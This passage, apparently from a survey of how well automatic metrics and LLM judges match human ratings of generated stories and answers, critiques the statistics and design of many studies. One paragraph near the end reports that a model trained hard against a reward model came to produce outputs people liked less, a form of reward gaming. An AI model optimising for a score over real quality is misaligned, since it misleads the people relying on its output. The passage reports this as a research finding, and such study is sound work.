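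The rule filters out careless workers, since someone rating at random would pass only 16% of the time (two chances in five on the human story, times two in five on the damaged one). But it also removes anyone who read carefully and found the human story mediocre. Such readers can't have been rare, since human stories averaged only 3.76 points in HANNA. OpenMEVA also cut off its longer human stories after about 250 words, which is a fair reason to rate them lower.

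The rule therefore builds the assumption that the human text is better into the ratings, just as a reference-based metric builds it into its scores. The correlations cover only the machine stories, so the rule affects them only through the choice of raters. If anything, this should favour reference-based metrics, because the remaining raters are those who liked the reference, yet BLEU did not correlate with their ratings. The rule does more harm where machine texts can be as good as human ones, because it would discard honest ratings.

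#### How well UNION's lead holds up

OpenMEVA's workers deducted points for the same kinds of fault that UNION had learned to detect. UNION's correlation with their ratings is therefore evidence that it detects those faults, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish a good story from one that is merely free of errors. Much of the overall correlation came from distinguishing between generators. Among stories from a single generator, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.32 for short stories and between 0.02 and 0.15 for longer ones.

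In *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues (2021) retrained UNION and compared its scores with new ratings of how plausible stories were. The Spearman correlations were 0.22 on short stories and 0.19 on longer ones, lower than the 0.46 and 0.45 in Guan and Huang's own test.

Ghazarian and colleagues thought that UNION's damaged stories didn't look enough like real machine errors. They instead damaged a story's outline, had a language model write a new story from it, and trained newer classifiers on the results. Their best metrics reached correlations of 0.56 on short stories and 0.74 on longer ones. But half of the test stories were written by people and half by GPT-2. The metrics had learned to tell human stories from machine ones, and that alone would produce a high correlation if people found most of GPT-2's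 stories implausible. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the higher correlation on longer stories.

### Long answers judged by experts

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired better-informed judges, who had degrees in one of seven fields, including biology, law and history. The judges compared two answers to a question from Reddit and explained their choice, which took 15 to 30 minutes per comparison. Some pairs contained a GPT-3 answer and a popular human answer, and others contained a popular and a less popular human answer.

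The table shows each method's pairwise accuracy on the experts' choices and on two older sets of comparisons that Xu and colleagues reused. One set comes from Krishna and colleagues' study, and the other compares answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web before answering.

| Method | Experts (129 pairs) | Krishna and colleagues, human against model (419) | WebGPT, model against model (1,923) |
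|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 58% | 43% | 53% |
| BERTScore | 57% | 46% | 51% |
| BLEURT | 62% | 42% | 54% |
| Pick the longer answer | 68% | 61% | 57% |
| GPT-3 trained on human choices | 69% | 60% | 59% |

Two experts agreed on about 80% of pairs, so a better metric could score much higher. The three reference-based metrics could score only 109 of the 129 expert pairs, because the history questions had no other answer to serve as a reference. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and the results for ROUGE and BERTScore are consistent with guessing. Picking the longer answer did better than BLEURT, but the difference is also within the margin of error.

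In the middle column, all three reference-based metrics did worse than guessing. People chose the human answer in 81% of those comparisons, while the metrics tended to score the model's answer higher. Krishna and colleagues had already found this problem with ROUGE, and BERTScore and BLEURT have it too.

Length isn't a dependable measure of quality either. When people compared WebGPT's answers with human ones, they judged the shorter answer more coherent 62% of the time. The experts mostly explained their preferences by citing correct facts, completeness and ease of understanding. These can conflict, which may be why a single score has trouble measuring quality. One expert preferred GPT-3's answer on baldness because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, while the human answer gave only one theory. If the reference had also given only that theory, the extra content would not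 have raised the fuller answer's score.

Metrics with a narrower purpose sometimes did better. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents instead of a reference answer, matched people's judgments of factual accuracy in 69% of 149 WebGPT pairs. It matched their judgments of overall quality only 50% to 54% of the time.

There is little evidence about essays, and the closest comes from these long answers. A reference could be of some use in scoring an essay that explains why people go bald, because any good version should include certain facts. An essay that argues for or against a policy is harder to score this way, since two excellent essays can reach opposite conclusions. Without ratings of actual essays, it is unclear how well a reference would work for either kind.

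### Retelling a story with one change

Reference-based metrics should do better when the task gives the writer less freedom. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) designed such a task in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. The writer gets a five-sentence story and a replacement for its second sentence, and must change the ending to fit. In one example, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris. Her plane originally lands and she visits museums, but in the changed version it crashes and kills everyone on board.

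Qin and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of 800 endings. The metrics correlated fairly well with ratings of whether an ending kept to the premise and the plot. But only versions of BERTScore correlated positively with ratings of whether the ending took account of the change, and that correlation was weak.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat*, a 2026 paper on the same task by Liu, Muston and colleagues, reports an average correlation with human ratings of 0.30 for an LLM-based score and 0.17 for BERTScore. The two figures don't seem to come from the same test. The 0.30 comes from new ratings of 200 retellings for logic, coherent structure and completeness, while the 0.17 apparently comes from the 2019 ratings, which covered different texts and criteria. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (2021) used a third set of ratings, for coherence, and found correlations of 0.33 for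 BERTScore and 0.26 for BLEU. These results don't establish that the LLM-based score works better on this task, or by how much, but they do suggest that reference-based metrics work better on it than on free stories.

Agreement with human raters depended on the LLM. Across the four qualities that Liu and colleagues' raters judged, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the median human rating, while those of two smaller open models specialized in evaluation had correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. A typical human rater's correlation with the median of the other two raters was 0.40. This comparison slightly favored Gemini, because a median of three ratings contains less random error than a median of two. The raters were the paper's own authors, although they didn't know who had written each story.

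Even on this narrow task, a model can get a high overlap score by copying the original ending, because human writers tend to change as little of it as they can. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on human endings, and in its version of the Paris story, Kimmy and her classmates die in the crash and then go shopping and sightseeing. They trained another copy of the model using an LLM judge's scores as the reward. ROUGE-L averaged 0.84 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, but in a blind comparison on 50 stories, one reader preferred the second model's version 72% of the time.

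### Novels

At the other extreme of length, Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 new novels, with an average length of 121,000 tokens, and used their average ratings on the book site Goodreads as the human judgment. A novel has no reference, so they compared ways of using an LLM to score it. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ with the readers' ratings on 150 test books. (Yang and Jin call these correlations system-level, but each data point is one book.)

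| Method | $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o revises its score after every chapter | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o scores a summary | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o scores each chapter, then averages | 0.15 |
| NovelCritique scores a summary | 0.28 |

NovelCritique is a small Llama model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 books. Its $\tau$ of 0.28 means it would put about 64% of pairs of books in the readers' order, compared with 58% for GPT-4o's best result. With 150 books, chance alone can produce a $\tau$ of about 0.11 in either direction, so the differences among GPT-4o's results are too small to rank the methods. NovelCritique's lead over GPT-4o is larger, but it was trained on reviews by the same kind of readers whose ratings it had to predict.

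These figures are lower than UNION's correlations, but the tasks are hardly comparable. A published novel is rarely incoherent from one sentence to the next, whereas many GPT-2 stories were easy to mark down for that kind of fault. Goodreads ratings also come from people who chose to read the book, so a romance and a thriller can have the same average without anyone having compared them.

### Stories from recent models

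*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 human short stories from r/WritingPrompts and 20 stories from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people rated the stories from one to five on 11 dimensions, such as originality, surprise, fluency and overall creativity, without knowing who had written them.

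On average, the raters gave the AI stories 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), and the human stories did not score significantly higher on any dimension. In 2021, OpenMEVA could treat a low rating of a human story as a sign that the rater was careless, but that rule would make no sense for these stories.

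Tutone and colleagues tested seven automatic scores, none of which compares a story with a reference for the same prompt. One is perplexity, and others measure how varied a story's words, sentence meanings or grammatical patterns are. The Creativity Index measures how much of a story consists of word sequences not found in a huge collection of web text.

Most of the correlations with human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated with rated creativity at 0.07. The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and elaboration. Perplexity correlated negatively with ratings on almost every dimension, so readers slightly preferred more predictable stories.

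Dropping the reference removes the penalty for differing from one particular story, but the new score still has to measure something that readers value. Variety and rarity are poor measures of quality, since a story can be full of rare phrases because it is original or because it is incoherent. UNION did better on older stories because it was designed to detect faults that readers minded and that were common in those stories.

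Each story had only about 2.2 ratings, so random error in the ratings accounts for part of the weak results. But even if two people's ratings of the same story correlated at only 0.3, a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of about 0.7 with the average rating. Random error therefore can't reduce a good metric's correlation to 0.07. Translation is another concern. Nearly all the raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, which may have hidden some differences in style between human and AI writing.

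Unlike the human raters, the LLM judge in this study, Llama 3.3 70B, rated almost every story highly. It gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, effectiveness, elaboration and value, so its scores on those dimensions didn't distinguish between the AI stories. It scored the human stories significantly lower on all 11 dimensions, although they still averaged 4.90 for creativity.

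Among the human stories alone, the judge's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.23 with human ratings of creativity. The correlation was highest for elaboration (0.31) and lowest for surprise (0.01). So many scores were at or near the maximum that there was little variation to correlate. Asking which of two stories is better might have revealed differences that scores out of five hid. Llama 3.3 was also well behind the best models of 2026. Tutone and colleagues chose it because its weights are public, which lets others repeat the test, and they leave open whether stronger judges share its preference for AI stories.

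## Studies that correlate scores with rankings of systems

A metric that judges single stories poorly may still rank story-generation systems fairly well. The most thorough test of this used the HANNA story dataset, on which Chhun and colleagues calculated correlations with human ratings for 72 metrics, both across single stories and across systems. For ratings of complexity, the best correlation was 0.59 across single stories and 0.96 across systems.

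### HANNA at both levels

Ten systems each wrote one story per prompt for 96 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, for a total of 1,056 stories including the human ones. Three were storytelling systems (Fusion, HINT and TD-VAE). The other seven were general language models from 2018 to 2020, including GPT and two versions of GPT-2, which Chhun and colleagues trained further on stories from the forum. The three raters of each story agreed only modestly, but each system's average on a criterion comes from 288 ratings.

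Chhun and colleagues calculated the text-level correlation over the ten machine stories for each prompt, then averaged the 96 results. They left the human stories out at both levels because people rated them far above the machine stories.

Most of the text-level Kendall correlations were weak (below 0.3) or moderate (0.3 to 0.5). At the system level, most were between 0.4 and 0.7, so the metric and the raters ordered 70% to 85% of system pairs the same way. The table shows the metric with the highest Pearson correlation for each criterion. An asterisk marks a metric that uses no reference.

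| Criterion | Best over single stories | $r$ | Best over systems | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | BARTScore with the prompt* | 0.43 | ROUGE-S | 0.80 |
| Coherence | Repeated three-word sequences* | 0.38 | BaryScore | 0.88 |
| Empathy | S3 | 0.33 | BaryScore | 0.90 |
| Surprise | Words not in the prompt* | 0.33 | BARTScore | 0.93 |
| Engagement | BERTScore (recall) | 0.43 | DepthScore | 0.93 |
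| Complexity | chrF | 0.59 | DepthScore | 0.96 |

ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with any gap between them. S3 is a trained metric from summarization research. BaryScore and DepthScore represent each text as a set of embedding vectors and measure the distance between the two sets.

For systems, a reference-based metric correlated best with human ratings on every criterion. For single stories, simple counts of repeated or new words correlated best on two criteria. When Chhun and colleagues combined the results across criteria and correlation coefficients, chrF ranked first for single stories and BARTScore for systems, and BLEU was in neither top five. They recommended chrF and BARTScore over BLEU and ROUGE. They thought that metrics could compare systems with reasonable accuracy, but they still strongly advised using human ratings.

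Even HANNA's text-level correlations are much higher than those from OpenMEVA, where BERTScore's correlation with overall quality was at most 0.13. One reason may be that HANNA compares texts only within a prompt, so it doesn't matter that some references are easier to match than others. Two other possible reasons are text length and the fact that HANNA's raters saw the reference.

### Length and absolute values

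Across single stories, chrF had the highest Kendall correlation with complexity of the 72 metrics, at 0.43. ROUGE-1 recall had 0.41 and story length had 0.40, so the best metric was hardly better than a word count. The raters' instructions help explain this, because they defined a complex story by features that take up space, such as an intricate plot, realistic characters and precise descriptions. Recall also tends to rise with length.

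Length is an even better predictor at the system level. Compression, a statistic borrowed from research on summaries, is here the length of the prompt divided by the length of the story. Its correlation with complexity over the ten systems was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the best metric. Some of the best metrics may therefore correlate with complexity largely because better systems wrote longer stories. Testing this would require comparing systems whose stories are equally long.

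HANNA's tables omit the sign of each correlation because Chhun and colleagues published absolute values. For a given prompt, compression falls as the story gets longer, so it ranks the stories in exactly the reverse order to length. One of the two must therefore correlate negatively with complexity, but the table lists both correlations as 0.40.

Taking the absolute value of a correlation makes sense for a distance such as BaryScore, which is 0 for identical texts and rises as they diverge. For a similarity score such as BLEU, however, it would make a reversed ranking of the systems look like a success. Taking absolute values also raises the correlation expected by chance. Over ten systems, a metric that returned random numbers would have an average absolute Kendall correlation of about 0.2.

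### Ten systems and one outlier

With only ten systems, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.96 runs from about 0.83 to 0.99, and the intervals around the more typical, lower values are far wider. Chhun and colleagues tested the differences among the top three metrics for each criterion and found none significant, so the order of the winners in the table above means little.

Removing the human stories also left one outlier in the data, the system HINT. People gave HINT an average of 1.86 points across all criteria, and the other nine systems between 2.14 and 2.73. HINT is about four median absolute deviations below the median system, and about five on complexity alone, which makes it an outlier by the rule that Mathur and colleagues proposed for translation contests. Any metric that scores HINT's stories far below the others gets a much higher Pearson correlation as a result.

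Chhun and colleagues recalculated the correlations as they removed the weakest systems, going from all ten down to the top four. On most criteria, the correlations fell considerably after they removed a few systems and rose again when only a handful were left. They took this as a sign that metrics can compare a few systems of similar quality, or a larger number of varied ones.

The rise at the end could just as well result from the small number of systems. For two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores, the absolute value of Pearson's $r$ averages 0.27 with ten systems and 0.50 with four, so even random scores would seem to correlate better as the list got shorter. The initial fall is harder to attribute to chance, which would tend to produce a rise.

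The six criteria are also not six separate tests, because people ranked the ten systems in the same order for coherence as for engagement, and in nearly the same order for surprise. A metric's Kendall correlation with coherence across systems therefore had to equal its correlation with engagement, whatever the metric measured. The criteria differed more on individual stories, where the Kendall correlations between them ranged from 0.16 to 0.62.

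HANNA's systems were mostly good or bad at everything, which makes it hard to validate separate metrics for separate qualities. To validate a metric for surprise, for example, researchers would need systems that are good at surprise and bad at coherence, or the reverse. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends separate scores of this kind in place of a single benchmark of narrative quality.

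### Two metrics that fail at pairwise comparison

Chhun and colleagues also tested whether the metrics can be used to tell which system in each of the 45 pairs is better and whether the difference is more than luck. They repeatedly drew random samples of the stories and gave each pair one of three labels: the first system is better with 95% confidence, the second is better with 95% confidence, or the result is uncertain. They did this once with the human ratings and once with each metric's scores, then measured how well the labels matched.

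Reference-based metrics again did better than the others, and surprise was the hardest criterion. But BaryScore and DepthScore, which had some of the highest correlations, did so badly that Chhun and colleagues called them very unsuited to comparing pairs of systems. (Two of HANNA's authors had helped to develop BaryScore, so they had no motive to exaggerate its faults.)

These two results are hard to reconcile. One version of BaryScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with four of the criteria, which for ten systems means it ordered 40 of the 45 pairs as people did. The order of the averages therefore can't explain its failure. The confidence labels might, if BaryScore varied so much from story to story that most of its differences counted as uncertain, or if its differences counted as certain for pairs that people could not separate.

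The failure may also have come from reading the scores in the wrong direction. A lower BaryScore is better, so a program that treats the higher score as better would get almost every pair backwards. Taking the absolute value hides this error in a correlation but not in a pairwise label. Chhun and colleagues don't mention reversing the scores or explain the failure. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence against these two metrics, but it is still a good reason to state each metric's direction when reporting pairwise results.

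### LLM judges on the same stories

*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) had four LLM judges rate each of HANNA's stories from one to five on the six criteria. The judges were GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, all weak by the standards of 2026. This time the paper calculated the text-level correlation over all the stories in one list, so the values aren't directly comparable with those from 2022.

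The gap between story-level and system-level correlations was as large as before. Over single stories, the best judge, Beluga-13B, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.25 with the human ratings, compared with at most 0.18 for the older metrics. Over systems, its correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.57 for BARTScore and BERTScore. A single human rater had a correlation of 0.73 with the average of all three raters. This comparison slightly favours the human because the average includes the rater's own scores.

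Beluga's advantage over many of the older metrics was statistically significant for single stories (p < 0.01) but not for systems. There were far fewer systems than stories, and no system-level comparison had a p-value below 0.11.

When Beluga judged every story three times, it gave much the same ratings each time, but they often differed from the human ratings. The reliability of its average rating was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the criterion, so inconsistency doesn't explain its weak results on single stories. Some of the disagreement must come from random error in the human ratings, which were much less reliable.

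In one version of the test, the LLM judges also saw the human-written story for the prompt. This tended to lower their correlation with human judgments across individual stories and raise it slightly across systems. A reference therefore does not clearly help an LLM judge evaluate stories, even when the judge is told not to rate the reference.

Chhun and colleagues then used two of the judges in place of people to rate stories by five newer models. Beluga gave the newer models' stories average scores of 3.84 to 4.08 and the human stories 3.42. A reference-based metric with the human stories as references could not have scored the newer models' stories higher than the human ones, even if they were better. But the evidence for trusting the judges came from ten systems that people had scored between 1.86 and 2.73, so it reveals little about how well the judges rank stories that are about as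 good as human ones.

### MAUVE: comparing two collections of texts

MAUVE, which He and colleagues tested with gibberish, compares a collection of a system's texts with a collection of human texts. A system's story about a missing son therefore doesn't have to resemble a person's story about a dead dog, as long as it is the kind of text that people write. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) calculates the score as follows:

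1. They take 5,000 machine texts and a set of human texts, all continuations of prompts of the same kind.
2. A language model, GPT-2 Large by default, turns each text into one vector.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts all the vectors, human and machine together, into 500 groups of similar texts.
4. They count what share of the human texts and what share of the machine texts falls into each group. This gives two histograms, $P$ for people and $Q$ for the machine.
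5. They measure how far apart the two histograms are.

A system can differ from human writers in two ways. It can write texts that people would hardly ever write, such as the same sentence over and over, or it can fail to write some kinds of text that people do write. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, can capture both errors, depending on which histogram comes first:

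$$\text{KL}(A\,|\,B) = \sum_{j} A_j \log \frac{A_j}{B_j}$$

If a group contains machine texts but no human ones, $\text{KL}(Q\,|\,P)$ is infinite. MAUVE therefore compares each histogram with a mixture of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, which is zero only where both are zero. Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q|R_\lambda)},\ \ e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P|R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

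The constant $c$ only changes the scale and is usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve, and it equals 1 only if the two histograms are the same.

Suppose there are only two groups, comic and tragic stories. Half of the human stories are comic, compared with 90% of the system's. At $\lambda = 1/2$ the mixture is 70% comic and 30% tragic. The two divergences are 0.116 and 0.087, which gives the point (0.56, 0.65). If half of the system's stories were also comic, every point would be (1, 1) and MAUVE would be 1, even if none of its comic stories were funny. With 500 groups, unfunny stories may well end up in a different group from funny ones, but that depends on whether the vectors reflect the difference.

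MAUVE compares collections of texts, so it has no text-level correlation with human preference and can't be used to pick the best of ten drafts. Its validity therefore depends on how well it ranks systems.

#### The original human study

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on continuations of web pages. They generated the continuations in eight settings, combining four sizes of GPT-2 with two methods of choosing the next word at random. Online workers saw pairs of continuations and said which was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. The researchers used these choices to rank the settings.

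| Score | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Perplexity compared with human text | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Self-BLEU (similarity among a system's own texts) | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

These are Spearman correlations. The value of 0.95 means that MAUVE's ranking of the eight systems differed from the human ranking only in two swapped pairs of neighbours. With the simpler sampling method, people preferred the small GPT-2 to the medium one, and MAUVE also scored the smaller model higher. When GPT-2 always picks the most likely next word, it produces endlessly repetitive text, which got a MAUVE score of 0.02, compared with 0.94 for the best method.

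Still, eight settings of a single model family are a narrow test, and none of the ratings were for stories. For stories, Pillutla and colleagues compared MAUVE with the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell machine texts from human ones. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for self-BLEU. Both the classifier and MAUVE measure how far machine stories differ from human ones, so their agreement doesn't show that readers would like the stories with a high MAUVE score.

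#### A case where people preferred the lower score

*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared two newer ways of choosing GPT-2's next word. Contrastive decoding favours words to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small model does. Contrastive search uses one model and favours probable words, but penalises words whose vectors are close to those of earlier words, to avoid repetition.

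Four native speakers compared the two methods on 150 prompts. They chose the text that seemed more likely to have been written by a human, considering its coherence, fluency and content. MAUVE scores here are out of 100.

| Texts | MAUVE, decoding | MAUVE, search | People chose decoding | People chose search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33% | 65% |
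| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32% | 67% |

MAUVE scored contrastive decoding well above contrastive search in all three domains, but people preferred contrastive search by about two to one in each. The disagreement cannot be explained by saying that MAUVE measures human likeness rather than quality, because the judges' question was close to the one on which MAUVE had done best in the original study.

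In earlier human comparisons that Su and Xu cite, however, people preferred contrastive decoding to two common sampling methods in every domain, and MAUVE scores matched that preference each time. The metric's errors all involve contrastive search, possibly because contrastive search produces unusually predictable text. Readers may like predictability (in Tutone and colleagues' data they slightly preferred predictable stories), but it makes a collection of texts less like the human one, and any difference from the human collection lowers the MAUVE score, even one readers like.

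Su had helped develop contrastive search, which is a reason for some caution, although the judges came from an outside company and the ratings are public. Su and Xu suggest that a balance of diversity and coherence matches human preference better than MAUVE does. They measure coherence as the probability of the text under another language model. Contrastive search favors probable words and penalizes repetition, so it is likely to do well on both measures. Neither measure works alone, because always picking the most likely word gave the best coherence score of any method but almost no diversity.

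The comparison also depends on where the texts are cut off. Su and Xu computed MAUVE on the first 128 tokens of texts of up to 256 tokens, and repetition tends to get more annoying as a text goes on. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (2024) shows how much the cut-off can matter. It compares contrastive search with a variant that adjusts to the model's uncertainty, using five cut-offs in each of the same three domains.

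| Stories cut at | Contrastive search | Adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 84.2 | 87.0 |
| 96 tokens | 87.8 | 83.7 |
| 128 tokens | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| 160 tokens | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| 192 tokens | 79.4 | 83.4 |

On stories, the method with the higher MAUVE score changes twice as the cut-off moves from 64 to 128 tokens. On Wikipedia texts, the variant leads by 10.9 points at 160 tokens and trails by 6.1 at 192. Part of this is sampling error, because fewer texts reach a longer cut-off (1,947 of the variant's stories at 64 tokens but 518 at 192). A lead of a few points on MAUVE is therefore not good evidence that one method is better. The gaps in Su and Xu's study were larger, between 8 and 13 points, and all in the same direction.

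### BERTScore against an LLM judge in 2026

The systems in the studies above are all versions of GPT-2 or similarly old models, except for the five that only LLM judges rated. The children's book test by Hyeon and colleagues includes much stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Across its 32 configurations, BERTScore correlated with the average score of three LLM judges at 0.54 (Pearson) and 0.70 (Spearman). This looks like the moderate success that reference-based metrics usually have at the system level.

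However, the 32 configurations combine only 13 text-writing models with different image and speech generators, and configurations with the same text model have identical narrations. The three strongest text models appear four times each. Readers can use the published averages to recalculate the correlation with each text model counted once.

| Writers included | Pearson's $r$ |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.54 |
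| Without AnyGPT | 0.23 |
| Without AnyGPT and Dynin-Omni | 0.75 |

AnyGPT had by far the lowest BERTScore and the lowest score from the judges, and it wrote pages more than three times as long as the references. Little correlation remains without AnyGPT. But Dynin-Omni, which had the highest BERTScore and only middling scores from the judges, lowers the correlation, and removing both models makes it higher than it was with all the systems included. BERTScore could therefore be a poor guide or a fairly good one, given these data. The Spearman correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, falls from 0.70 to about 0.63 when each writer counts once.

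The standard of comparison here is also a model rather than a group of people. Humans checked the judges on only ten of the 900 pages. When Hyeon and colleagues restricted the judges to the same ten pages, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.78. Agreement with the judges is therefore only indirect evidence of agreement with readers.

The judges also had the reference, and one of the four criteria in their text score was whether the narration agreed in meaning with the original page. BERTScore is supposed to measure nearly the same thing, so some of the correlation comes from comparing two measures of similarity to the same text. That part of the correlation would not be evidence that BERTScore measures the quality of a free story, which can be good without agreeing with the original at all.

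## Studies with references written by language models

Reference-based metrics have had their best results on open-ended tasks when scoring chatbot answers against references written by other language models. In Chang and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena comparisons, BLEU with five such references gave the higher score to the answer people preferred in 74.2% of cases. In Xu and colleagues' tests of long answers, ROUGE with human-written references did so in only 43% to 58% of cases.

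### BLEU against Chatbot Arena votes

Chang and colleagues drew 900 comparisons without ties and had nine language models write a reference answer to each prompt. Some models refused some prompts, which left 889 comparisons. They tested BLEU alongside two reward models and a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
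| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The margin of error on each figure is about three percentage points, so BLEU with five references clearly beats the length rule, but its gap to the reward models could be partly due to chance. The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would narrow the gap. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when all three used a single Claude reference. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, so their errors must partly differ.

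For one of the prompts, BLEU gives a higher score to the answer with the right format and the right fact. The prompt asks for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The reference has a heading for each language and gives the figure as 6.1 billion. The answer with the same headings and figure has a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other answer, which gives wrong figures, has 0.10. Many Chatbot Arena prompts are of this kind. When Chang and colleagues sorted about 18,000 comparisons by topic, about 44% were questions or requests for advice, and another 12% were about code. A story prompt has no comparable fact that a good answer must share with the reference.

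The age of the data probably helped too, because the votes date from 2023, while most of the reference writers were models from 2024 and 2025. The reference was therefore likely to be better than both answers, so resemblance to it was a sign of quality.

### Quality, length and number of references

Reference quality mattered most. With references by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, BLEU did worse than the length rule.

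It is less clear that a model should write the reference. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written and model-written references on a range of requests to chatbots. Human references worked better for LLM judges, but model references worked better for a metric that compares embeddings. Model references may suit the embedding metric because the answers being evaluated also come from models and have similar layout and phrasing. If so, model-written references succeed partly because of this shared style.

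Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest reference writers, did worse than Claude because its references were longer. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, BLEU was less accurate when the difference in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched word sequences in long texts obscure the informative ones.

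BLEU's brevity penalty is another possible explanation. Suppose two answers have 100 and 120 words. Against a 450-word reference, their penalties are $e^{1-4.5} = 0.03$ and $e^{1-3.75} = 0.06$, so with equal n-gram precision the longer answer scores about twice as high. Against a 160-word reference, the penalties are 0.55 and 0.72, so differences in matching words affect the ranking more. With very long references, ranking answers by BLEU is close to ranking them by length.

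More references also helped, but the design makes it hard to say why. The set of two had references by Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude's were added only in the set of four. The gain from two references to five therefore includes the effect of adding a better writer. Extra references also fix the length problem, since the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the text being scored. Compared with a single reference by Claude, five references added at most about two points.

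### How far the result reaches creative writing

Chang and colleagues split the larger set of 18,219 comparisons by type of task, again using human votes as the standard and one Claude reference per prompt. BLEU came closest to the reward models' performance on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two equivalent expressions can look quite different.

That is the best evidence in BLEU's favour on creative tasks, but the writing category is broad. Of its roughly 4,200 comparisons, about 1,100 are role-playing, 390 are summaries and 130 are edits. The rest are labelled only "writing", with no separate result for stories. The figures also don't show which differences between answers BLEU detected. An answer that refuses the request, ignores the required form or stops after two lines will match a good reference less well, and people will like it less. BLEU could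 agree with people about such answers without being able to choose between two competent stories with different plots, and this test doesn't isolate those cases.

### Training a model to score high

Using a metric as a training target is a harder test than checking its agreement with votes, because training pushes a model towards any text that scores high, whether or not it is good. Results with ROUGE were discouraging in 2020, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, studied summaries of Reddit posts. They generated several summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and repeated this with larger and larger batches. Quality, as people judged it, peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by a reward model. (Reward models failed eventually as well: when Stiennon and colleagues trained a model hard enough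 against one, its scores came to correlate negatively with human preferences.)

ROUGE also became less accurate as the summaries improved. It agreed with human preferences on about 57% of pairs from ordinary fine-tuned models, but on only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is no better than guessing. The reward models' agreement on those pairs was still 62%. People preferred the best model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length, so moving closer to the reference could hardly count as an improvement.

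#### BLEU as a reward

Chang and colleagues revived the idea with a newer training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in this case, and the metric scores each of them. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation, the strength of the push is

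$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Only score differences within a group matter, so it does no harm if some references are harder to match than others. But dividing by $\sigma_r$ makes small differences count as much as large ones. BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.14 give the same training signal as 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50. If the small differences come from chance matches on common words, the model learns from noise.

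The training prompts were mostly writing tasks, and people wrote 45% of the references. The table gives average scores, out of 100, on four chatbot benchmarks judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
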